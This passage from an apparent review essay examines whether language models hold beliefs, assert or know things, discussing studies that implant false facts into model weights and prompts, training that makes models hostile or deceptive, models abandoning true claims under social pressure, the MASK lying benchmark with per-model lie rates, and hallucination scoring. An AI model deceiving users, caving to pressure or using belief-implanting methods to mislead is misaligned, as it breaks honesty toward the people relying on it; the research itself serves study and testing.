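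Researchers could separate these explanations by combining Smolin and Wilder's method with a probe. They would look for a direction in the activations that tracks z across many patients, then shift the activations along it while leaving the profile unchanged. If a single estimate guides both the model's stated probability and its thirteen decisions, they should all change by about the amounts the formula predicts. If only the stated probability changes, the model probably reaches its decisions some other way.

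## What holds the belief, and does it last?

A degree of belief has to belong to something. Suppose two drivers ask the same chatbot about the King's Road on the same evening. The first mentions that a burst pipe has closed the road until Friday, and the chatbot plans her week around the closure. The second says that engineers have just finished the repair and reopened the road, and the chatbot sends him that way. Both drivers sound credible, and nothing in either conversation contradicts them. The same weights produced both answers, so if the weights hold the belief, a single believer takes the road to be both closed and open. If each conversation has its own believer, there are two believers who disagree.

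### The weights, the conversation or the character

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates for what holds a model's beliefs. They point out that even someone who regards those beliefs as a useful fiction faces this question, since she has to decide which outputs to attribute to the same believer.

The model itself, meaning its architecture and weights, is the obvious candidate, because what a chatbot can tell people about Paris comes mostly from training, and every conversation draws on that training. Chalmers rejects the model as the believer for three reasons. A set of weights is an abstract object, which could exist without anyone ever running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, as a believer's mind would. And the same weights behave so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of beliefs fits them all. The last reason is the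 most serious, but it counts against some beliefs more than others. For example, the two drivers' chatbots disagree about the pipe but would agree about the capital of France.

A particular computer is a worse candidate for holding the belief, because one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the instance, which is the model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware.

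The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to hold beliefs. The model runs again for each token, and he argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for every token and that later runs use them. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first 100, it can draw on 64,000 of these connections to earlier runs, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this stored information resembles a plan. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found a feature for "rabbit" active before the line had begun.

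Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights already determine these stored results. When a conversation moves to another server, the provider usually recomputes them from the transcript. But this hardly matters for belief, because when the first driver mentions the pipe, the model forms a state that affects its advice many sentences later, and that is a large part of what a belief does.

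Some services switch models during a conversation, for example to pass a hard question to a reasoning model. Chalmers wants a candidate that lasts through the whole conversation, so he favours the thread, the series of instances that handle the conversation one after another. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind begins at the switch, because the new model can't use the old one's stored results. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". The driver's pipe is less troubling than the rabbit, because it is in the transcript, where either model can read it.

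The remaining candidate is a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. It then gave hostile or deceptive answers to some unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Later work suggests that such training shifts a model's activations along a direction that represents an evil character. They also cite a study in which the direction that marks claims as true or false depended on the persona. Ordinary role-play, such as speaking as Charles Darwin, seems to leave this marking largely intact, so a chatbot that plays Reg the cabbie has probably not acquired Reg's beliefs.

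Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They edited only the results the model had stored during its own earlier turns, shifting them about 15% towards its usual assistant persona. They then asked it ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. They regard this as preliminary evidence that a persona persists because the model draws on its own earlier states.

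A persona could be the believer in two ways. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins whenever the persona changes within a conversation. On the model-persona view, the same mind is present in every conversation where a given model adopts the same persona.

| Candidate | The two drivers | The persona changes midway | The service switches models midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One believer | Same believer | New believer |
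| Instance | Two believers | Same believer | New believer |
| Thread | Two believers | Same believer | Same believer |
| Instance-persona | Two believers | New believer | New believer |
| Model-persona | One believer | New believer | New believer |

The instance-persona view has the awkward result that a new believer starts out already knowing what the driver told the old one. On the model-persona view, one believer again holds that the road is both closed and open. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a case like this and compare it to a person who believes different things at different times because she has had different experiences. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who changes her mind has given up the earlier belief and can notice the conflict, whereas the two conversations happen at the same time and neither has access to the other.

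Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the instance view and the two persona views. For a belief that a model picks up from a user, the instance seems the best choice, because nobody could predict what the chatbot will tell the second driver without knowing what he told it. What a model learned in training is harder to assign to one conversation.

### Five lines of reasoning about one patient

Instances can also diverge when they start from the same information. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on their three kinds of case: patients, games of Werewolf and social science experiments. For each of 30 cases of each kind, they had the model reason about the case five separate times, without asking it to settle on a number. They then asked for a probability five times for each piece of reasoning, returning to the end of the reasoning each time. This gave 750 answers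 per model for each kind of case.

If the reasoning made no difference, answers from the same branch would be no more alike than answers from different branches. Smolin and Wilder measured the difference with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

Suppose the branches' average answers for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and so do repeated answers within a branch. Both variances are then 100, so the coefficient is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5. The actual coefficients were typically around 0.5, so about half of the variance in a model's answers about one case depended on which reasoning it happened to produce.

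The coefficient leaves out the differences between cases, so it doesn't show that half of the belief belongs to the instance. For example, every branch may agree that a healthy 25-year-old is unlikely to have kidney disease. In a second test, Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and its stated probabilities from its decisions, using evidence from either the same branch or another branch of the same case. Evidence from another branch predicted fairly well, but evidence from the same branch generally predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin. It is therefore useful to say that DeepSeek thinks a certain player is the werewolf, though it is often more accurate to say that this instance of DeepSeek thinks so.

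The other half of the variation appeared even after identical reasoning, so one stated figure is only a rough guide to what an instance believes. The coefficient also can't show why the branches differ. In one branch, the model may have picked up a detail in the patient's history that it missed in the others, as one of two equally trained doctors might. Or a randomly chosen early word may have steered the rest of the reasoning. The experiment also doesn't favour the instance view over the persona view, since the model was presumably the same assistant in every branch.

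### Facts trained into the weights

Researchers can also put a claim into a model's weights and test whether the model treats it as something it knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their main method was to train the model on 40,000 documents that another model had written as though the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried putting the claim in a persuasive prompt and editing the weights directly, though direct editing worked poorly.

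One of the implanted claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the trained models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, but they differed when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the trained ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

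Training was less effective at instilling blatant falsehoods. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A believer could do this if, as Porot and Mandelbaum hold, people store beliefs in separate fragments, though it is hard to say which response shows what the model believes.

A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, so its results didn't predict which claims a model would maintain when challenged. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training data ended. The researchers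 caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does.

An implanted belief can also outlast a change of weights. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained a pretrained model on invented documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added the change to the post-trained version of the same model:

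grafted weights = post-trained weights + (pretrained weights after the documents − pretrained weights before them)

The documents described invented companies, people or AI systems as real. To measure belief, Nutter and colleagues asked the model whether each was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. In Qwen3-14B, the average probability of "real" rose from 25% to 98% after grafting, and to 95% when they trained the post-trained model directly. Direct training did more damage to unrelated beliefs. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, the probability of "real" was 3% before either method, 18% after grafting and 53% after direct training.

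A belief that survives being added to another set of weights is hard to attribute to one conversation. But the grafted models didn't always act as the documents described. The documents described an AI system with a habit, such as promoting itself, and Nutter and colleagues scored how strongly each model showed that habit. The grafted Llama 3.3 70B was at least as sure as the directly trained version that the invented things existed, but it scored only 42.5 out of 100, against 74.6 for the directly trained version and 27.2 for the original. The grafted model may still hold the belief, since a person can believe that an AI system promotes itself without promoting herself.

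Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effect of such training without retraining the model for each new claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag before each document, and then put new claims in the tag. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model still abandoned the new claims under push-back more often than claims trained into the weights individually. The weights make the model ready to accept whatever the tag states, while any belief in the particular claim belongs to the instance. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes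 the claim.

### Giving way under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested claims that the models had learned in the ordinary way. They call a belief core if giving it up would force widespread changes in one's other beliefs, as giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would. They expect a believer to protect such a belief even when she can't answer an argument against it. They tested claims about arithmetic, the shape of the Earth, evolution and the Moon landings, as well as the less central claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

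They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each conversation opened with a false claim, which the model rejected, and continued with 20 turns of pressure. None of the turns contained evidence about the claim itself. The pressure included appeals to friendship or trust, and arguments that the model couldn't be sure of its convictions because they were only products of its training.

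The October models typically gave way within three to eight turns. When asked to stop hiding behind its training data, one DeepSeek model agreed and wrote, "The Earth is flat." Some of the February models resisted appeals to friendship but yielded to arguments about whether they could know anything. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models didn't treat these claims as core beliefs under the tested conditions.

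Their standard for failure is strict. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave way there in any run, but didn't report how often it did. If a model gives way at a particular turn in one conversation out of ten, the chance of at least one failure there in five runs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. They also counted openly suspending judgement as giving way. The prompts discouraged pretence, and the researchers excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but a model could still pretend without saying so. They suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the claim changes when it gives way.

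In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied how ordinary persuasion affects six models' stated beliefs on general facts, medical questions and social bias. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes in stated belief came at the first persuasive turn. Asking models to state their confidence made their stated beliefs erode faster. Training models to resist persuasion had very uneven results. GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6% robustness and Mistral 7B rose from 35.7% to 79.3%, while Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures.

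### How stable a belief has to be

A high robustness score isn't always a good sign, because a model that never changed an answer would score 100%. Whether a believer should change her mind depends on the reasons she has been given, and Sokol and colleagues gave the models no reason to think the Earth is flat. Their sceptical argument also applies to people, few of whom have checked the Moon landings for themselves. The sensible reply is to keep the belief while admitting that one can't answer the argument, but none of the models did this at the point where it gave way. Each withdrew the belief when it ran out of rebuttals.

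Slocum and colleagues' debate raises the opposite worry. The implanted claims were false and the opponent pointed out real contradictions, so a model that stuck to 450°F may have failed to respond to good evidence. But from the model's position, thousands of documents supported the claim and one stranger disputed it. A tester could separate stubbornness from reasonable confidence by giving the model records from a bakery where every cake baked at 450°F burned and every cake baked at 350°F came out well. A believer should change its mind after seeing these records, even though it might resist the stranger.

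People are less steady than Sokol and colleagues' standard requires. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, about three quarters of the participants agreed at least once with a group's plainly wrong judgement about the length of a line. Some later said they had known the answer was wrong and hadn't wanted to stand out. Most participants would have failed a standard that counts any lapse, yet nobody concludes that they had no beliefs about the lines. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people with the conversations used in their study. They predict that people would more often concede the argument and keep the belief, which seems likely for arithmetic but is untested.

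Belief doesn't have to last long either. Someone who can't form new memories still believes it is raining when she sees rain through the window, and takes an umbrella because of it. An instance's belief about the burst pipe can likewise be real even if it ends with the conversation. But a belief has to last long enough to explain more than one answer, and it shouldn't disappear merely because someone seems to disapprove. If a model drops any claim as soon as anyone challenges it, we can predict very little by attributing beliefs to it.

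How to interpret a lapse also depends on what holds the belief. The DeepSeek model's weights were the same after it called the Earth flat, and a new conversation would start from those weights without the earlier pressure, so at most one instance lost the belief. The appeals to intimacy may also have drawn the model out of its assistant persona, as the long conversation about consciousness did with Qwen. Researchers could check this by tracking the model's activations turn by turn. If the activations moved away from the assistant persona just before the model called the Earth flat, a defender of the instance-persona view could say that the assistant never stopped believing the Earth was round, and that another character had begun to answer.

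## When an output asserts something or expresses a belief

If a different character had begun to answer when the DeepSeek model wrote that the Earth is flat, the sentence didn't express a belief of the assistant's. People also produce sentences they don't believe, for example when they act in a play or read out someone else's letter. Suppose a chatbot has read on a traffic service that the King's Road is jammed, and it writes to a driver, "The King's Road is jammed." Four conditions may have to hold before this sentence expresses a belief:

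- The sentence means that the King's Road is jammed.
- The chatbot has a state with that content.
- The chatbot produced the sentence because of that state.
- The chatbot could have said something else while it was in the same state.

The list combines conditions that different philosophers set. Nearly everyone requires meaning, since meaningless marks express nothing. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content, while interpretationists accept a state that consists in a pattern of behaviour. Sita's beliefs led her to give the directions she gave, and her example supports the condition that the state produce the sentence. Bernard Williams tied assertion to the freedom to say otherwise. A road sign that reads "King's Road closed" has meaning but meets none of the other conditions.

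### Meaning without a mind

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training a language model on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*). Text gives a model only the form of language, such as which words appear and in what order. Meaning connects words to something outside language, and the text doesn't supply that connection. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would have the same problem, because each definition would only lead her to more Chinese.

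Grindrod replies that the statistics of a text can carry information that isn't stated in it. In 2013, researchers used text alone to place words as points in a space with many dimensions. They found that the step from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen", though nobody had labelled any word as male or female. This is a good answer to the claim that text carries no information about meaning. But a sceptic can object that the result relates words only to other words. A model could learn that queens are female and that no queen is a king without anything connecting the word "queen" to an actual queen.

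Grindrod looks outside the model for that connection. He doubts that models have mental states that represent the world. He argues that a model trained on an elaborate invented language whose words referred to nothing would probably still predict the next word very well. He also finds it odd that meaning should depend on posttraining, because pretraining accounts for most of what makes models impressive. This second reason is weaker now that developers rely more on posttraining, and what makes a system impressive may not be what gives its states their function. These objections don't undermine his main argument, because he holds that a model's sentences can have meaning even if the model has no mental states.

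Grindrod takes one version of this argument from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named, can recognise it, and add to what the community associates with its name. Consumers only pick up that information. People who drive down the King's Road are producers, while someone in Ohio who has only read about it is a consumer. Her sentences are still about the road, just as sentences people write today about Aristotle are still about him. Grindrod counts language models as consumers because they have absorbed the information associated with a name and can use it flexibly, but depend on people who have dealt with the thing itself.

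Evans also required a speaker to intend to join in the existing use of a name, mainly because many names are ambiguous. Plenty of English towns have a King's Road. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions a proposal that later events can settle what a word referred to. On that proposal, if the chatbot goes on to suggest turning off at Sloane Square, it was writing about the road in Chelsea. A chatbot with live traffic data isn't purely a consumer, since it can tell people something new about the road. But it still relies on a traffic service and may be unable to recognise the road itself.

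Ruth Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker. She holds that people keep using a word or a type of sentence because it benefits both speakers and hearers. They keep making statements, for example, because statements give hearers true beliefs often enough to be useful. This history gives each statement the function of producing true beliefs, whatever the speaker is thinking and even if the statement misleads the hearer. If an ant on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", it hasn't written anything, because the function of those words doesn't explain why the marks are there.

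Grindrod thinks this function helps explain a model's words. In pretraining, the model analyses the circumstances in which people used each word, and this analysis affects when the model produces that word. A program that chose each word based only on the previous one would have analysed too little. Grindrod admits that models meet Millikan's condition quite differently from people, who don't learn to speak by analysing an enormous body of text.

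Existing language can't give meaning to a name that nobody has used before. Suppose the chatbot works out a detour, calls it "the Fulham wiggle", and uses the name for the rest of the conversation. Millière and Buckner describe several responses to this problem. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, use interpretationism to attribute to the model an intention to refer to the new thing. Explaining what "The King's Road is jammed" means doesn't require such an intention, because the chatbot didn't invent any of those words.

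Grindrod's argument therefore seems to work for ordinary sentences, even if Bender and Koller are right that a model trained only on text doesn't understand what it writes. A sentence can mean something that its source doesn't understand, as when someone reads out a message in a language she doesn't speak.

### From a state to a sentence

A sentence can match a belief without expressing it. Suppose the driver writes, "I bet the King's Road is jammed again," and the chatbot agrees because raters rewarded agreement in posttraining. If the chatbot has also marked the road internally as jammed, its answer matches what it takes to be true but doesn't express that belief, just as a line in a play doesn't express the opinion of an actor who happens to agree with it.

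Researchers could test where the answer came from by editing the internal mark, as in the umbrella example. They would change it from "jammed" to "clear" and leave the driver's message unchanged. If the chatbot now writes that the road is clear, its original answer probably depended on the mark. If it still agrees with the driver, the answer probably came from a tendency to agree.

### A machine that cannot be insincere

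In *Deciding to believe*, an essay in his 1973 book *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams imagines a machine that takes in information and prints sentences. What it prints follows directly from its state. If it prints something false, it has either received false information or broken down, so it can't be insincere. For this reason, Williams says he should have put "assertion" in scare quotes when he applied the word to the machine. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, quote his explanation that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

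Unlike the output of Bernard Williams's machine, the output of today's chatbots depends partly on chance, but this difference matters little. If his machine tossed a coin to decide what to print, nobody would call it insincere for printing the result.

More importantly, a chatbot's output depends on its task as well as on how it represents the world. When a chatbot writes as Reg the cabbie that the road is clear, and then books a real taxi that avoids it, it seems to have written something it didn't believe, but it was playing a part the driver had asked for. Suppose an engineer adds a switch to Bernard Williams's machine that makes it print the opposite of what it otherwise would. The machine will then print falsehoods even when its information is correct, but only the engineer has decided anything. A chatbot that misleads people because it was instructed to may be much like this machine,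 with the instructions acting as a more sophisticated switch.

A chatbot that misled people selectively, without being told to, would be harder to explain this way. A tester could give a chatbot the goal of selling more rides on another route, then vary whether the driver can check the traffic himself. If the chatbot made up traffic jams on the King's Road only when he couldn't check, its answers would depend on what it took to be true about the road, what it was trying to achieve, and what it expected him to find out, which would be quite close to deciding what to say.

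Expressing a belief doesn't seem to require being able to say otherwise, though. A child too young to lie still expresses a belief when she says that there is a dog in the garden. The first three conditions therefore seem to be enough. Being able to say otherwise matters for sincerity, because nobody can be honest or dishonest without some choice about what to say.

### Whether the chatbot asserts anything

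People can assert things they don't believe, as liars do, so a chatbot's sentence might be an assertion even if it expresses no belief. Williams and Bayne give several reasons to take this possibility seriously. Part of a chatbot's function is to inform people. Chatbots also seem to use words for different purposes, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories, and people mind a false sentence much more in an answer than in a story. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot that writes "The King's Road is jammed" can usually explain why, defend the claim if a driver doubts it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be false.

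Many accounts of assertion require more. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, the chatbot would have to intend the driver to believe that the road is jammed, to recognise this intention, and to believe it partly because he recognises the intention. The chatbot would need to keep track of what the driver thinks, which models did unreliably in the studies available to Williams and Bayne in 2024. They add that Grice's account may be too demanding even for ordinary conversation between adults.

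According to Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025), a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the first requirement, but one that developers have also trained to give correct answers may.

As Williams and Bayne summarise the account, sanctioning has three conditions: hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. A driver who has twice been stuck on a road the chatbot called clear will trust it less, so the chatbot meets the first condition. It may meet the second because raters' judgements shaped it in posttraining. But it doesn't meet the third, because nothing bad happens to it when the driver stops trusting it. To show why the third condition matters,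 Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, yet it hardly seems to assert anything. They think having something to lose would probably require being conscious or caring about something. Schlangen (2025) similarly holds that nothing counts as a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences.

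This demand may be too strong. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still assert that the will is in the desk. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is taking part in a practice that depends on most speakers having something to lose, but then perhaps a chatbot could take part too.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever suggest changing the theory of assertion instead, setting aside features peculiar to human speakers until some notion of assertion fits machines. One theory they discuss says that to assert something is to commit to withdrawing it if it proves untrue. A chatbot that withdrew "The King's Road is jammed" whenever the traffic service reported a clear road would behave as this commitment requires, though a sceptic could say it only behaves as if it had committed itself. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever haven't worked out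 the looser theory or shown that it improves on existing ones.

Williams and Bayne take an intermediate position. When someone asks a toddler about her day and she answers "zoo!", she is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may only partly grasp what she is saying and what her listener knows. They call this proto-assertion, and they think the chatbot's sentence about the King's Road is one too. On their view, the objections show that chatbots have the features of assertion only in part. The thermometer with the button doesn't qualify, because it can't explain or defend a reading. Green and Michel, whom they quote, deny that asserting comes in degrees. That seems too strict about toddlers, but the term "proto-assertion" does cover very different speakers, since a chatbot can defend its claim far better than a toddler can but hasn't been to the place it describes,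 as the toddler has.

The assertion might also belong to somebody else. Nickel compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old who voices her father's request when he sends her to the shop for flour. Similarly, if a transport authority puts a chatbot on its website and commits to standing behind whatever it writes, "The King's Road is jammed" is arguably the authority's assertion. A general-purpose chatbot is different because nobody at the company that made it has considered the King's Road or endorsed its answers in advance.

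Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty for both chatbots. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing herself, but someone who decides what to say on another's behalf makes assertions about what that person thinks. A chatbot is more like the second speaker because it composes its own answers, so it would have to meet the conditions for assertion after all. Responsibility for a false answer is a separate question, since a company can be responsible for a faulty product that asserts nothing.

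On another view, users only pretend that the chatbot asserts things, as children pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine. The driver would then be treating "The King's Road is jammed" as a line spoken by a fictional character, though he could still learn about the traffic from it. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots in the same category as calculators, although the two differ in more than how easy it is to pretend that they assert things.

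### Testing for lies

Lying means contradicting what one believes, so a test for lying must first establish what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does this, and notes that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy, so a model can score better on them just by knowing more.

Ren and colleagues' test has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model receives a request that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, perhaps in a press statement. They also ask it about the same fact neutrally, with three direct questions and, for yes-or-no facts, two indirect ones. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise they compare its belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and with its answer under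 pressure to measure honesty.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model counts as lying although its statement is true, because it contradicts its own belief.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by only about 12 and 9 points. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so current systems may have different rates.

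Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The honesty correlation is harder to interpret because evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief never count as lies, and smaller models give inconsistent neutral answers more often. A model with no stable beliefs would get a perfect honesty score, so part of the trend may come from larger models having more beliefs to contradict.

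The benchmark assumes that consistent answers to neutral questions reveal what a model believes. An interpretationist can accept this more easily than a representationalist, who would also want to examine the model's internal states. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one group of examples in which the instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. The benchmark asks no neutral questions in these examples, so it assumes that the model believes the fact in its instructions.

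The belief also has to stay the same under pressure. Ren and colleagues therefore left out requests that included supposed new evidence, since it might change the model's belief. But if the pressure brings out a different persona, the answers given with and without pressure may not come from the same believer.

Lying also requires an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues built that intention into their examples and didn't test for it separately. A chatbot that drafts a false press statement at a user's request may be more like a ghostwriter, who asserts nothing to the readers, than a liar. Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o about its answers, with the pressure removed. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled clearly honest or clearly lying. This is good evidence that the model can recognise its false statements. But a ghostwriter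 could also recognise the false statements she wrote, so the result doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone.

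## Whether models know things, and whether people can learn from them

When GPT-4o correctly reports that it lied in an earlier answer, people would naturally say that it knew the answer was false. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires a belief that is true and not just a lucky guess. On that view, a model without beliefs knows nothing, though it might still know a fact in a looser sense of "know" that doesn't require belief. Whether users can gain knowledge from a model is a separate question, since a thermometer doesn't know the temperature but people can learn it by reading one.

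### One fact and several definitions

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) tests philosophical definitions of knowledge on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model correctly answered yes when asked whether platypuses are mammals.

The traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues count the model as believing that platypuses are mammals because it is more confident in "yes" than in the alternatives. For a justification, they asked it to explain its answer step by step, and it defined mammals, listed the features that platypuses share with them, and noted that platypuses lack some of the usual ones. They conclude that the model knows the claim in this sense. Both the belief and the justification are open to doubt, because many of the theories of belief discussed earlier require more than a confident answer, and an explanation written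 on request may have nothing to do with why the model answered yes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliabilists judge a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it. They don't require the believer to have an explanation. A true belief about platypuses would then be knowledge if it came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. But it is hard to say which process that is. The model is probably very reliable if the process is "answering questions about well-known animals", and is much less reliable if it is "answering questions", although the weights and the calculation are the same in both cases.

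Fierro and colleagues also test a stricter notion of belief, on which a believer must accept everything that follows from her belief and nothing that conflicts with it. The model fails, they say, because it answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. This seems harsh, since a zoologist might also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, just as people who know about penguins say that birds fly. Nor does anyone accept everything that follows from her beliefs. Mathematicians accept axioms without already accepting every theorem that follows from them. The model passes on a more lenient definition, which they take from the philosopher J. L. Austin and which only requires the belief to lead to true conclusions most of the time on relevant matters.

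All of these definitions require belief, but Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, describe a kind of knowledge that doesn't obviously require it. A system has "instrumental knowledge" if it can perform a wide range of tasks, including giving mostly true and relevant answers. They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which people have when they use a mental model of how things are and how they behave. Machine translation may involve a lot of instrumental knowledge and very little worldly knowledge, so on their view Google Translate could translate "Dummkopf" correctly without understanding what an idiot is.

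| Definition | What a model needs besides the right answer about platypuses | Requires belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | A belief with a good reason behind it | Yes |
| Reliably formed true belief | A belief from a process that mostly produces true ones | Yes |
| Ability | Success with the fact across many questions and tasks | No |

An ability has to extend beyond one wording, as Yildirim and Paul's own example illustrates. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it gave the right answer (a ball on a box) every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. Newer models may well pass, but anyone who had seen only GPT-4's first ten answers would have credited it with knowing something about balance, when it may have known only which phrases go together.

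Fierro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% denied that language models know things and 11% thought they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% against and 34% in favour. Some of this disagreement is probably about what the word "knowledge" means, since about half of the computer scientists agreed that true belief is enough for knowledge, while about half of the philosophers disagreed.

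### How often models are wrong, and whether they signal it

A person who knows a subject can usually tell when a question is beyond her. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience to test this in models by letting them decline to answer. A model's index is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and questions it declines count as zero. The company also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

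In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20. In September, it reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. The other figures can be calculated from these.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% |
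| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 74% |

So when Fable 5.1 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one almost three times out of four. People mostly ask easier questions than these, and the table doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead them in daily use. It does show that the strongest models still answer many questions they should decline. A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, because a model can get one by declining nearly every question it would get wrong. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

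Part of the explanation may be how developers score their models. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes an OpenAI study which argues that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right averages 0.1 points, which is more than the model would get for declining to answer. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

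Models seem to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones internally. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) summarises research in which Anthropic found a circuit that makes a model decline to answer by default, and a signal for familiar names that switches the circuit off. The signal can fire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question, and the model then makes something up. A person can make the same mistake if she assumes she knows someone's birthday because she has heard of him.

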